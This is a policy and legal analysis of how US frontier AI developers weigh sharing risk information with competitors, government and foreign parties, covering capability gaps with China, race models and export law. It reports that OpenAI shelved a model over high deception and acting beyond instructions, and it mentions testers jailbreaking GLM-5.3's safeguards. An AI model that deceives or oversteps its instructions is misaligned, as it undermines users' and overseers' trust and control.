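# Sharing AI risk information under geopolitical rivalry: US developers, their competitors and national security duties

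## The competitors, the risk information they hold, and who wants it

Frontier developers are companies that build AI models at or near the highest level of capability. In the United States they include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. They test their models before release, which sometimes reveals a danger that nobody outside the company knows about, such as a way around the model's safeguards or a new ability to break into computer systems. Risk information is knowledge that helps others foresee, prevent or contain harm from AI. A developer that has such information must decide whether to share it, with whom and in how much detail, while competing with other American companies and with Chinese ones. National security rules also limit what it may tell foreigners.

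In 2026, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI discovered mathematical weaknesses in some widely used encryption while testing their companies' unreleased models. In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. They do not affect the post-quantum standards, which are newer encryption methods designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies had already told the US government. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) reported, without naming sources, that Google had made similar but lesser progress and that the Trump administration had asked the companies to pause this work. VandeHei also reported that one fear among intelligence officials was that China could steal the results.

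Two companies reached the same finding separately, which is a good reason to expect that a third will reach it too.

### Two layers of competition

American developers compete for customers, staff and computing capacity, and their leading models have similar capabilities. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, reported that Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, an aggregate measure of what a model can do. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the same score, while Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place. Less than three weeks later, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in the same newsletter, reported a new record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2. Its eight-point lead over Gemini 4 Argon is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, according to Epoch AI. With gaps of that size, a dangerous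 ability in one company's model is probably already present in its competitors' models, or will be after their next release.

The US and China also compete as states. Both governments treat advanced AI as a source of military and economic power, so a company's lead is also its country's. Bogaart and colleagues traced 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 to the US and about 10% to China, yet Chinese developers trail by months rather than years. Several of them publish open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter, and which no company or government can take back.

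An American competitor is therefore a rival in one layer and an ally in the other. A company that holds a model back for safety reasons can lose ground in both. In June 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that matched Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at carrying out long tasks on its own. The Trump administration was still debating how Anthropic should release Fable 5 and Mythos 5 at the time, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026).

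### How large the American lead is

There is no single figure for the US lead over China. Researchers usually estimate it by taking an open-weight model's score and finding how much earlier a closed model, one available only through its developer's own service, first reached that score. Because the best open-weight models are Chinese, the result is also a rough estimate of the gap between the two countries. The estimates differ in the abilities they cover and the date they count from.

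Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a general index and found that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind on December 3. The size of the gap depends heavily on the day chosen. Kimi was 64 days behind when Moonshot published the parameters on November 4, and the gap then grew by 29 days because no better open model came out. Moonshot had been selling access to Kimi since October 23 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*), and the gap measured on that day is 52 days.

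A measure of hacking ability is more relevant than a general score to the kind of dangers that Anthropic and OpenAI found. Barry made one for Epoch AI in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, with Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as the best open model. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs its own tests, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares two earlier Chinese models with closed ones. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the US Commerce Department, has published the longest recent estimate of the lag.

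| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability: Kimi K3.1 Pro (China) | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability: Amazon Ergo (US, open-weight) | 177 days |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cyber ability: GLM-5.3 (China) | 6–7 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Cyber ability: GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro (China) | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability: average of the best open-weight models since January | 4 months |
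| CAISI, spring 2026 | CAISI's own set of benchmarks: DeepSeek V4 Pro (China) | about 8 months |

A model with a high general score may score lower on hacking. Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind on Raschka's measure, but the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed its hacking ability well below that of the newest leading models.

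It is unclear whether the gap is closing. AISI's range for cyber ability was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so on that measure it has narrowed. For general ability, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average of about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026, which is no narrowing at all. (One contested explanation for Chinese progress, which Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) took from researchers at the software company Graphistry, is that Z.ai trained GLM-5.2 on the outputs of American models.)

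These figures all compare publicly released models. Raschka cautions that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. The encryption findings came from unreleased models, so a Chinese developer may take longer to repeat them than the table suggests, unless it also has unreleased models better than its public ones or steals the work.

One dangerous ability has already spread from a US developer to a Chinese competitor. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build working cyberattacks without human help, and gave it only to selected defenders. They found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 on August 14. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) judged it strong at the same kind of task and used simple techniques to get past its safeguards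 in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but other testers' results support their assessment. In an Epoch AI experiment that Bogaart and colleagues described, GLM-5.3 worked backwards from security fixes that Firefox users had not yet received and built attacks on six versions of the browser, for about $1,000 each. The defenders had a head start of a few months, and a developer with a new finding should probably plan for one of similar length.

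### What counts as risk information

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) is an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists three kinds of information that members exchange. Information about incidents is a fourth kind, which matters mainly for the law.

- Vulnerabilities are flaws that compromise the safety, security or intended working of a model. A typical one is a jailbreak, a technique that gets a model to produce what its safeguards should block.
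- Threats are attempts, or signs of attempts, to get into a model or tamper with it without permission. An example would be the network addresses of a group that is trying to copy a company's model parameters.
- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as help with biological weapons. The hacking skill of Mythos Preview belongs here.
- Incidents are events that have already happened: the group succeeds, and the parameters leave the building.

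Findings do not always fit one heading. The encryption case involves both a capability of concern, the models' ability to find weaknesses in encryption, and the weaknesses themselves. These weaknesses are vulnerabilities in the ordinary sense but fall outside the FMF's definition, which covers flaws in AI models, not flaws in the mathematics that banks and browsers rely on. Other developers need to know about the capability so that they can test for it and restrict it, while the people who run encrypted systems need to know which methods to replace.

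### Sharing, reporting and response

The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes "information sharing", "incident reporting" and "incident response" by timing, direction and purpose, though people often use the terms interchangeably.

Information sharing is continuous and runs in several directions among developers, researchers and governments. Its purpose is to learn about risks before they cause harm. Incident reporting starts only after a defined event and must happen within a set period. Reports go one way, usually from a company to an authority, so that the authority can oversee the industry. Incident response happens in real time, once someone has spotted an incident, to contain and repair the damage. A company's own staff lead the response and, depending on the case, may bring in lawyers, forensic specialists or a government agency.

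Suppose a developer discovers a jailbreak that probably works on its competitors' models too. Telling those competitors about it is information sharing. If a criminal then uses the jailbreak to do harm serious enough to meet a legal definition of an incident, the developer's notice to the responsible authority is an incident report. Blocking the technique and closing the criminal's accounts is incident response, and it should not wait until the report is ready.

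The distinction matters because companies will say less in a sharing forum if their comments can trigger a reporting duty. Near misses and odd signals, which fall below the reporting threshold, may then never be shared with anyone. A short deadline can also force a company to report before it understands the cause. The FMF uses these points to argue for narrow, precise reporting rules. Its members have an interest in that conclusion because the rules would bind them, but the claim that companies would share less is still plausible. The FMF also concedes, less conveniently for its members, that the power to receive reports does not give an authority the capacity to act on them.

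The Frontier Model Forum handles only the first of these activities among its members. In its slides for a government workshop in May 2026, the forum ruled out any role in mandatory incident reporting. Telling the forum about an incident therefore does not count as reporting it to the authorities.

### Who wants the information

A developer with a finding faces at least seven possible audiences, and some of them are better understood as gatekeepers.

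- CAISI belongs to NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. It tests American and Chinese models and wants to know what they can do and how well their safeguards hold.
- The National Security Agency (NSA) gathers signals intelligence, makes and breaks codes, and assesses the cyber capabilities of AI models. VandeHei describes it as the only federal agency with the skill and staff both to attack-test the best models and to handle an encryption crisis.
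- The Commerce Department's export office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, licenses exports of sensitive technology. Its concern is whether technical details in a warning would reach a foreign company or a foreign national.
- The Justice Department's antitrust division polices agreements between competitors. It has reason to look closely if talk about safety turns into talk about prices or release dates.
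- Competing developers can fix a shared flaw in their own models. They can also learn from a warning what the sender is working on.
- Foreign governments include allies with testing bodies of their own, such as Britain, whose AISI examined Kimi K3 jointly with CAISI. They also include China, whose networks may have the same weaknesses and whose intelligence services could use the details.
- The public, including every company that runs encrypted systems, needs to know what to do. It seldom needs the method of attack.

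The joint statement by Anthropic and OpenAI shows how companies can share different amounts of one finding with different audiences. The public learned that the weaknesses exist and that the remedy is to move to post-quantum encryption. The companies reported the weaknesses to the government, restricted access to the findings and did not publish their methods.

The government bodies on the list keep changing, so a developer should expect to revise its official contacts often. According to NIST, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the former US AI Safety Institute into CAISI in June 2025. The federal government has since adopted the term "super intelligence" for AI (Terrill, 2026, *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*). CAISI has therefore become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, though the old name remains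 common. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that three senior CAISSI officials were to move to the White House. President Trump has also announced a new body, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, and VandeHei names the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, as its leader.

### Duties, promises, commitments and requests

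Companies and officials tend to speak of "obligations" to share risk information. The word covers four things that differ in who can enforce them.

A legal duty comes from a statute, a regulation or a binding order, and the state can punish a breach. Under export law, for example, a company commits an offence if it sends controlled technology abroad without a required licence, however good its reasons.

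A contractual promise binds a company to the other party to the contract. A developer may have promised a cloud customer prompt notice of a security breach, or promised an outside tester that it will keep the tester's methods secret. If the developer breaks its promise, the customer or tester can sue, but a government agency outside the contract normally cannot.

A company that breaks a voluntary commitment risks mainly its reputation. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, have said they will move their own systems to post-quantum encryption by the first half of 2027, but that statement alone gives no customer or agency a right to enforce it. Some arrangements are voluntary to join but can include restrictions that bind a company once it has signed. FMF members chose to sign their sharing agreement of March 2025, which restricts what a recipient may do with the information.

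An official request comes from a public body that lacks the power to compel or has not used it. The reported request to pause work on encryption appears to be one. VandeHei could not establish whether every company complied. In their joint statement of December 5, the two companies do not announce a pause. They defend such testing as a way to give defenders time, and they endorse the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

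A request can be hard to refuse even when no law requires a company to comply, especially if the company expects the same officials to look at its next model. VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, and compares the NSA's role to "a secret regulatory regime", but does not explain the legal basis for that role. Whoever answers such a request should ask which legal text it rests on, who could enforce it and what would happen after a refusal, and should keep a written record of the replies.

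## Working out what a developer gains and loses by disclosing a risk

When the law lets a developer choose whether to share a dangerous finding, the developer can weigh what it would gain against what it would lose. Sharing will almost certainly take staff time, prompt awkward questions from customers and give competitors clues about the developer's current work. The details may also reach a foreign rival, which could use them to attack someone or to catch up.

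### A simple decision rule

Four quantities are enough for a first calculation. Let b be the developer's own benefit from sharing and c the commercial cost. Let q be the chance that sharing leads to a leak to a foreign rival, and L the developer's loss if that happens. The developer gains by sharing when

b > c + q × L

The benefit b includes the warnings that competitors send in return, goodwill among officials, and a lower chance of an accident that would damage the whole industry's reputation. All the quantities except q need a common unit, such as millions of dollars. The numbers below are illustrative.

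| Case | b | c | q | L | c + q × L | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 4 | 0.1 | 40 | 8 | Share |
| A leak does twice the damage | 10 | 4 | 0.1 | 80 | 12 | Stay silent |
| Twice the damage, but half the chance of a leak | 10 | 4 | 0.05 | 80 | 8 | Share |

Nobody can measure these quantities precisely, so the break-even chance of a leak, (b − c) / L, is often more useful than the rule itself. It is 15% when L is 40 and 7.5% when L is 80. If one manager puts the chance of a leak at 2% and another at 5%, they can still agree to share in both cases.

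Developers can easily overestimate both q, the chance that a rival obtains the finding because they shared it, and L, the loss if that happens. A rival may steal the finding from the developer whether or not it warns anyone, so q should cover only the risk that sharing adds. L should leave out whatever the rival would soon have discovered alone. If a Chinese developer would need another six months to find the encryption weaknesses itself, the American developer loses only the value of those six months through a leak.

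A developer can also usually share only part of what it knows, and each version of a warning has its own four numbers. In the second case above, suppose the developer leaves out the method of attack. The warning becomes less useful, so b falls to 8, but a leak would do much less damage, so L falls to 20. The expected loss is then 4 + 0.1 × 20 = 6, which is less than b, so the shorter warning is worth sending.

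### Benefits and losses that fall on others

The rule counts only the developer's own gains and losses. In the second case, the developer stays silent because it would gain 10 and lose 12 by sharing. If the full warning would also save competitors and their customers 15, the total gain would be 25 against a loss of 12, but the developer would still be 2 worse off and would stay silent. A reward worth slightly more than 2 would change its decision.

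The waste may be larger than this sum suggests, because when a warning drives a customer from the sender to a competitor, the competitor gains roughly what the sender loses.

A developer can also share too much, because a leak to a foreign rival hurts people other than the developer. At the starting point, where L is 40, the developer prefers to share. If a leak would also cause a loss of 250 to the rest of the country, the total expected loss from sharing is 4 + 0.1 × 290 = 33, while the total benefit is 25. The developer would still send the warning, and everyone together would be worse off. A government therefore has grounds to reward sharing some findings and restrict sharing others.

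### The economics of sharing security information

Economists studied a similar problem when the US government was encouraging companies to form Information Sharing and Analysis Centers, industry bodies that exchange warnings about computer attacks. *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) models two firms that spend money to protect their data. Each firm shares a fraction of what it learns, and the same fraction of its spending also protects the other firm. In the model, sharing costs nothing, and neither firm profits when the other suffers a breach.

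If a central body can enforce sharing, both firms gain. In the simplest version of the model, help from the partner replaces a firm's own spending dollar for dollar. For example, if each firm would spend 100 on its own and shares half of what it learns, each then spends about 67 and is as secure as before.

If one firm stops sharing but still receives its partner's information, its own spending falls to 50. The partner, which no longer gets help, goes back to spending 100 and passes on half of the results. If both firms stop sharing, each spends 100. Gordon and colleagues proved that when firms can choose how much to share, the only equilibrium (a situation in which no firm can do better by changing its own choice alone) is no sharing. A commercial cost or a risk of leaks would give firms even more reason not to share.

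Enforced sharing always lowers the firms' expected costs, but it can make a firm less secure. In one of the paper's examples, a firm that receives help cuts its own spending from 1.70 to 1.56, and its chance of a breach rises from 0.185% to 0.194%. AI developers could likewise spend less but face more risk if they relied on one another's tests and ran fewer of their own.

As a remedy, Gordon and colleagues suggest that the central body charge each firm for its partner's actual losses, minus the losses expected under full sharing and the best level of spending. Each firm would then bear the full cost of withholding information. However, the body would have to know how each member's spending affects that member's risk, and it is hard to see who could know that about frontier AI developers.

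Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, reached a more hopeful result by including customers in their model. Two firms choose how much to invest in security and how much information to share, then set prices. Sharing has a leakage cost, which grows with the amount a firm reveals and shrinks with the amount its competitor reveals. Sharing also makes customers trust both firms' products more, which increases demand. Under these assumptions, a firm that shares more leads its competitor to share more too. The benefits of sharing are greater for large firms and for firms whose products are close substitutes.

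Frontier developers fit that description well, but part of the gain in the model comes from weaker price competition, which antitrust law exists to prevent.

A developer that discloses a risk can be harmed by leaks, including leaks from the reporting centre itself. Gal-Or and Ghose describe two incidents at CERT, a government-sponsored centre that collects reports of security flaws. In January 2003, Next Generation Software Services accused CERT of passing its reports to third parties, including potential competitors, and broke off relations. In the other incident, a hacker intercepted CERT documents and posted details of a fatal flaw in a Sun Microsystems product to a public mailing list.

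The two models give different results mainly because only one includes customers who reward sharing. Business customers may notice and value an industry that fixes jailbreaks quickly, but they will probably never hear of a private warning that an AI model can help with biological weapons. Voluntary sharing is therefore more likely to work for jailbreaks than for capabilities of concern.

The Frontier Model Forum's members exchange information voluntarily, so a prediction of no sharing at all is too strong. Firms in Gordon and colleagues' model interact only once, whereas real developers deal with one another for years and can stop helping a member that never contributes.

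### How knowledge of rivals affects a race

Information can also change how carefully competitors build their own systems. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ (mu), and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster.

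A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A high μ means capability matters more than cutting corners.

Armstrong and colleagues calculated how much safety n teams choose in three situations. The results below are capped at the maximum of 1.

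- If no team knows any capability, even its own, each chooses a safety level of μ / (e × n).
- If a team knows only its own capability, x, it chooses x / (e × n − e + 1), so the weakest teams take the greatest risks.
- If every team knows every capability, the leader chooses its lead over the second team divided by e. At that level, the second team gains nothing by cutting its own safety to overtake.

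The chances of disaster in the next table come from putting sample values into the paper's formulas.

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Maximum capability (μ) | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All teams know all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In the first row, knowledge of the rival raises the chance of disaster from 33% to 42%, because a leader with a competitor close behind gives up safety to stay ahead. The second row shows an exception that Armstrong and colleagues point out. When enmity is lower and capability matters less, teams that know about each other can be safer than teams that know only about themselves. In every column, the chance of disaster rises with the number of teams.

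The model assumes that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, dropped that assumption for a race between two states. In their model, a state's chance of winning is 1 / (1 + e^(−m × lead)), where the lead is the difference in scores, m is the "decisiveness" of the race and e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718 (not enmity). With a lead of 0.1, a state wins 52% of the time if m is 1 and 88% of the time if m is 20, so cutting corners is much more tempting when m is 20.

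Whether it is dangerous for rivals to know each other's capabilities depends on how decisive the race is. In the main simulation, where enmity is high, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge when decisiveness (m) is below about 6, and more dangerous above that. Public knowledge has two opposing effects: a state that learns it is far behind may stop trying to win, but two states that learn they are close will cut back on safety.

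Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with history. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about missile production, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States responded with a rapid build-up. By 1961, when it learned the truth, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000. Reliable information might have prevented much of this build-up. The launch of the Soviet satellite Sputnik, by contrast, sped up the race by proving publicly that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead. President Eisenhower, who had not treated speed as a priority, changed course, and the United States launched its own satellite four months later.

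These cases illustrate the model but do not test it, because the paper picks one example for each combination of gap and information. Decisiveness is also hard to measure. The paper suggests that it is high when a new technology is a further version of an existing one, which is true of most new AI models. But AI developers overtake one another every few months, so a small lead is rarely decisive.

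The basic model assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster. An extension in which the loser's tests can also cause one fits AI especially well, because an AI model can do damage during a test, before anyone has won. In this extension, both sides choose less safety because neither can prevent a disaster by its own care alone.

### News about capability and news about hazards

In the race models, what competitors know about one another's capabilities varies, but they all already know how dangerous the technology is. The result that too much information can be dangerous therefore applies to an announcement such as "our unreleased model can break into a bank", but not in the same way to a report that a safeguard has failed.

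News about capability can speed up a race because it proves that something is possible, shows competitors how close they are and may help them catch up. Helping a hostile state catch up is a particular worry. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of technology races between states, finds that when rivals are only moderately hostile, the one behind does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. A leak that closes the gap could remove that restraint, and a developer should count this in L.

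A leader could also offer knowledge in exchange for restraint. *The IAEA Solution* describes a model in which the trailing state agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Export law would probably rule out many such offers from an American company to a Chinese one.

News about hazards can slow a race. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that safety rises or stays the same as the average harm a disaster would do to the competitors increases. They were considering differences between democracies and autocracies, but a convincing warning should have a similar effect if it persuades a rival that a disaster would harm it more than it thought. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) goes further, arguing that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

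*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion. In its model, competitors race no matter how large the catastrophe would be, because it would also hit a competitor that held back. If holding back does little to prevent the catastrophe, the danger is no reason to let the other side win.

The disagreement is partly about who suffers the harm. *To regulate or not* (2019) presents a model in which careless developers move faster than careful ones but bear the risk themselves. Many AI hazards are at least partly of this kind. If an AI system deceives its users or breaks out of a test, its developer can lose customers and secrets and face lawsuits. Warnings about such hazards are the most likely to change a competitor's behaviour, because the competitor has a selfish reason to listen. Warnings about a distant catastrophe that everyone would share are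 easier to ignore.

Even a frightening warning may lead only to more checks. During the wartime project to build an atomic bomb, the physicist Edward Teller feared that an explosion could ignite the atmosphere and privately urged the US government to delay. The team did the calculations, found this unlikely and went ahead, though the worry lasted until the first test. Emery-Xu and colleagues say the project rushed partly because it didn't know how much progress Germany had made. Albert Einstein later said that if he had known Germany would fail, he would have done nothing to support the bomb.

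Competitors may suspect that a developer's warning is a trick to slow them down. They have more reason to believe the warning if the developer has itself given something up out of caution, for example by holding back a product.

Some findings contain both kinds of news. If a developer reports that its model found weaknesses in widely used encryption, the report warns everyone who relies on that encryption, but every other developer also learns what to try. The sender can reduce the second effect by limiting the details it shares. Competitors need to know which behaviour to test for, how serious it is and what reduced it. They seldom need the sender's benchmark scores, training methods, computing budget or release date. Leaving those out reduces both c and L and barely changes b.

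### Competitor clauses in safety frameworks

The race models suggest that a developer will relax its safeguards when a competitor does. OpenAI has reserved the right to do so in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for testing and safeguarding dangerous models. When it updated the framework in April 2025, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It set four conditions:

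- It would first confirm rigorously that the risk landscape had changed.
- It would publicly acknowledge the adjustment.
- It would assess that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It would still keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out this clause. Its conditions make it much narrower than a promise to match the least careful competitor, but OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met them. If several developers had such clauses, each could loosen its rules a little in response to the others, which is how Armstrong and colleagues describe a race to the bottom.

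On September 1, 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still linked to the April 2025 version as the framework in use. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) had reported in August that the company was preparing another version, so anyone assessing OpenAI would need to check whether the clause and its conditions are still in the framework.

The clause makes information about safeguards commercially valuable. If a developer reports that its safeguards failed, a competitor may have a reason to weaken its own. A developer that knows nothing about a competitor's private safeguards may also wrongly conclude that the competitor has none. Confirming which protections are in place would make that error less likely while revealing little about a model's capabilities.

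OpenAI arguably could have used the clause in August 2026, when Z.ai released GLM-5.3 with weak safeguards. Within days, OpenAI was tightening its own rules. According to eWeek, it paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards). *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) put the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%.

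In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI gave its own hazards as its reasons, referring to an incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face and to early evidence about an upcoming model, Astra. On September 1 the company concluded that Astra met its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. Under the framework, that finding required stronger safeguards before release.

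### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September and planned to release its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, but confirmed on September 28 that it would not. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception. The model was also willing to go beyond what people had asked it to do without checking back, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

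By cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI gave up a model that observers expected to be a major improvement, especially at handling tasks without human help, according to Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied*. OpenAI did not have a comfortable lead either, since GPT-6 Astra only shared first place with an Anthropic model on Epoch AI's index that autumn. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader with an equally capable rival chooses no safety at all. OpenAI's decision is strong evidence against such a simple picture of race pressure.

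The model probably fails here because it has only one prize, whereas a developer that skips a release can compete again with the next one. A cautious developer therefore loses some sales and some months rather than the whole race.

The case is weaker evidence that OpenAI would put safety first when it stood to lose a lot by doing so. A model that deceives people and exceeds its instructions is a poor product, and customers might have punished the company for it. Gangwar notes that OpenAI had launched two other models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, only the week before, so it had other new products to sell. It was also short of computing power. On September 11, Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan because of demand for Astra. A better test would be a model that customers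 love and that endangers only people other than those customers.

According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI said that its pause in training and evaluation hurt its competitive position and argued that a company that holds back alone can fall behind. OpenAI has an interest in making this argument because it supports the common rules the company wants. The decision rule also implies the same conclusion, since c is smaller when competitors accept the same restraint.

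The announcement was mostly news about a hazard. Competitors learned which behaviours to look for but little about how to build the model. However, OpenAI confirmed the decision only after The Wall Street Journal had reported it earlier that day. Once a story is out, silence no longer protects a company from embarrassment, so most of c disappears from the calculation.

### Whether talk of a race creates one

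Some critics object to describing AI development as a race. They argue that when companies and officials keep saying China is about to win, they give both sides a reason to hurry and so create the race they describe. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) examines the view that a country, usually the United States, should try to reach artificial general intelligence before anyone else. Anyone who holds this view has reason to avoid rules that slow their own side and to try to slow the other. A main assumption of the view is that some other actor is already racing or soon will be, and each side can take the other's speeches as evidence for it.

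The missile build-up of the 1950s supports the objection, because the United States was responding to a false boast by Khrushchev. Emery-Xu and colleagues similarly argue that unfounded hype about rapid and certain AI progress can make states careless by persuading them that a small lead would be decisive. Their own example has not held up well. They considered the excitement over language models premature because experts in 2023 still thought transformative AI was decades away.

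The usual reply is that developers would still compete for customers, and governments for military power, if nobody used the word "race". People also use the word to argue for restraint, as OpenAI did in September 2026, when a headline read *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026).

The reply is right about the incentives, but it does not justify exaggeration. Even accurate statements can do harm if two hostile competitors learn from them that they are nearly level. A developer can avoid most of this problem by describing the hazard in its warning and leaving out claims about who is ahead. If the recipient needs to know how soon a rival could have the same ability, the developer should give a dated estimate, say which ability it covers and include the range of uncertainty.

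## Finding out which national security duties apply

Weighing the benefits and drawbacks of sharing information makes sense only where the law gives a developer a choice. Some US laws forbid a company to share certain information, in a few cases even with its own staff. Others require it to report certain events within days. A developer's lawyers should check the prohibitions first, because the developer can't take back information it has sent, and even the shortest reporting deadline allows 24 hours.

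### Classified information and government contracts

Executive Order 13526, the main US order on classification, lets officials classify information only if the government owns or controls it, or if it was produced by or for the government. They must also expect its disclosure to damage national security. A discovery a company makes on its own computers with its own money normally does not meet the first condition. The encryption weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found were therefore probably unclassified when the companies found them.

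An agency's reply to the company may well be classified. If NSA analysts mention which foreign systems still rely on a weak method, an employee can easily leak this by merging it with the company's own notes. Before contacting any agency, a developer should write down and date what it knows, so that it can later show that a warning came from its own work. The cyber threshold under the executive order of June 2, 2026 is classified, so an employee who learns that a model only just passed it cannot tell a competitor.

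Patent law is an exception to the ownership rule. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the government can order a patent applicant to keep an invention secret even if the government has no stake in it. A developer that tried to patent a code-breaking method could receive such an order.

Government contracts can restrict unclassified information too. A common clause in US defence contracts requires the contracting officer's approval before a company releases unclassified information about the work. Another requires the contractor to report a cyber incident that affects protected defence information within 72 hours. The developer may not have signed the contract itself. The Pentagon used Anthropic's Claude Gov models through partners' platforms, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), so some of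 the relevant promises may be in the partners' contracts.

The order also records that a Pentagon security agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. A clearance binds a company to the government's security rules for contractors, but it also lets somebody there receive a classified warning.

### Nuclear information

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 has a stricter rule for what it calls Restricted Data. This is all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of special nuclear material (plutonium and enriched uranium), or on the use of that material to produce energy, except what the government has declassified. Lawyers call this data "born secret" because the definition covers it from the moment someone creates it, even if no official has marked it as classified and its creator has no connection to the government.

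An AI model might combine facts from physics papers into a nuclear design detail that the government still protects as Restricted Data. A safety team that asks a model nuclear questions could therefore end up holding Restricted Data, and it usually can't tell, because many of the guides that list what is secret are classified. If the team suspects that it has, it should stop the test, lock down the output without emailing it to anyone, and call the Energy Department. Anyone who passes on Restricted Data intending to harm the United States or help another country can go to prison for life.

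It is doubtful how much of this rule courts would uphold when the information comes from public sources. In 1979 a federal judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, which the writer had pieced together from unclassified material and interviews. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information, so no appeals court decided whether the ban was constitutional. A developer with a worrying output would be unwise to break the rule in the hope that a court would strike it down.

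### Technology under export control

Most findings about AI models involve neither classified information nor nuclear weapons, so export law matters more often. The Export Administration Regulations cover physical goods, software and "technology", which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes as information needed to develop, produce or use a product. A statistic about failed safeguards isn't needed for any of these, but a step-by-step method for getting attack code out of a model is harder to classify.

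Counsel then looks for the technology on the Commerce Control List. The entry and the destination determine whether the company needs a licence. A lot of technical information has no entry and can go to most countries without a licence.

One entry covers technology for developing "intrusion software", which defeats a computer's protections. It excludes vulnerability disclosure, but only when a developer describes a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it so that they can fix it. Technology for defeating encryption comes under a different entry, so counsel should not assume that the exclusion covers the encryption findings.

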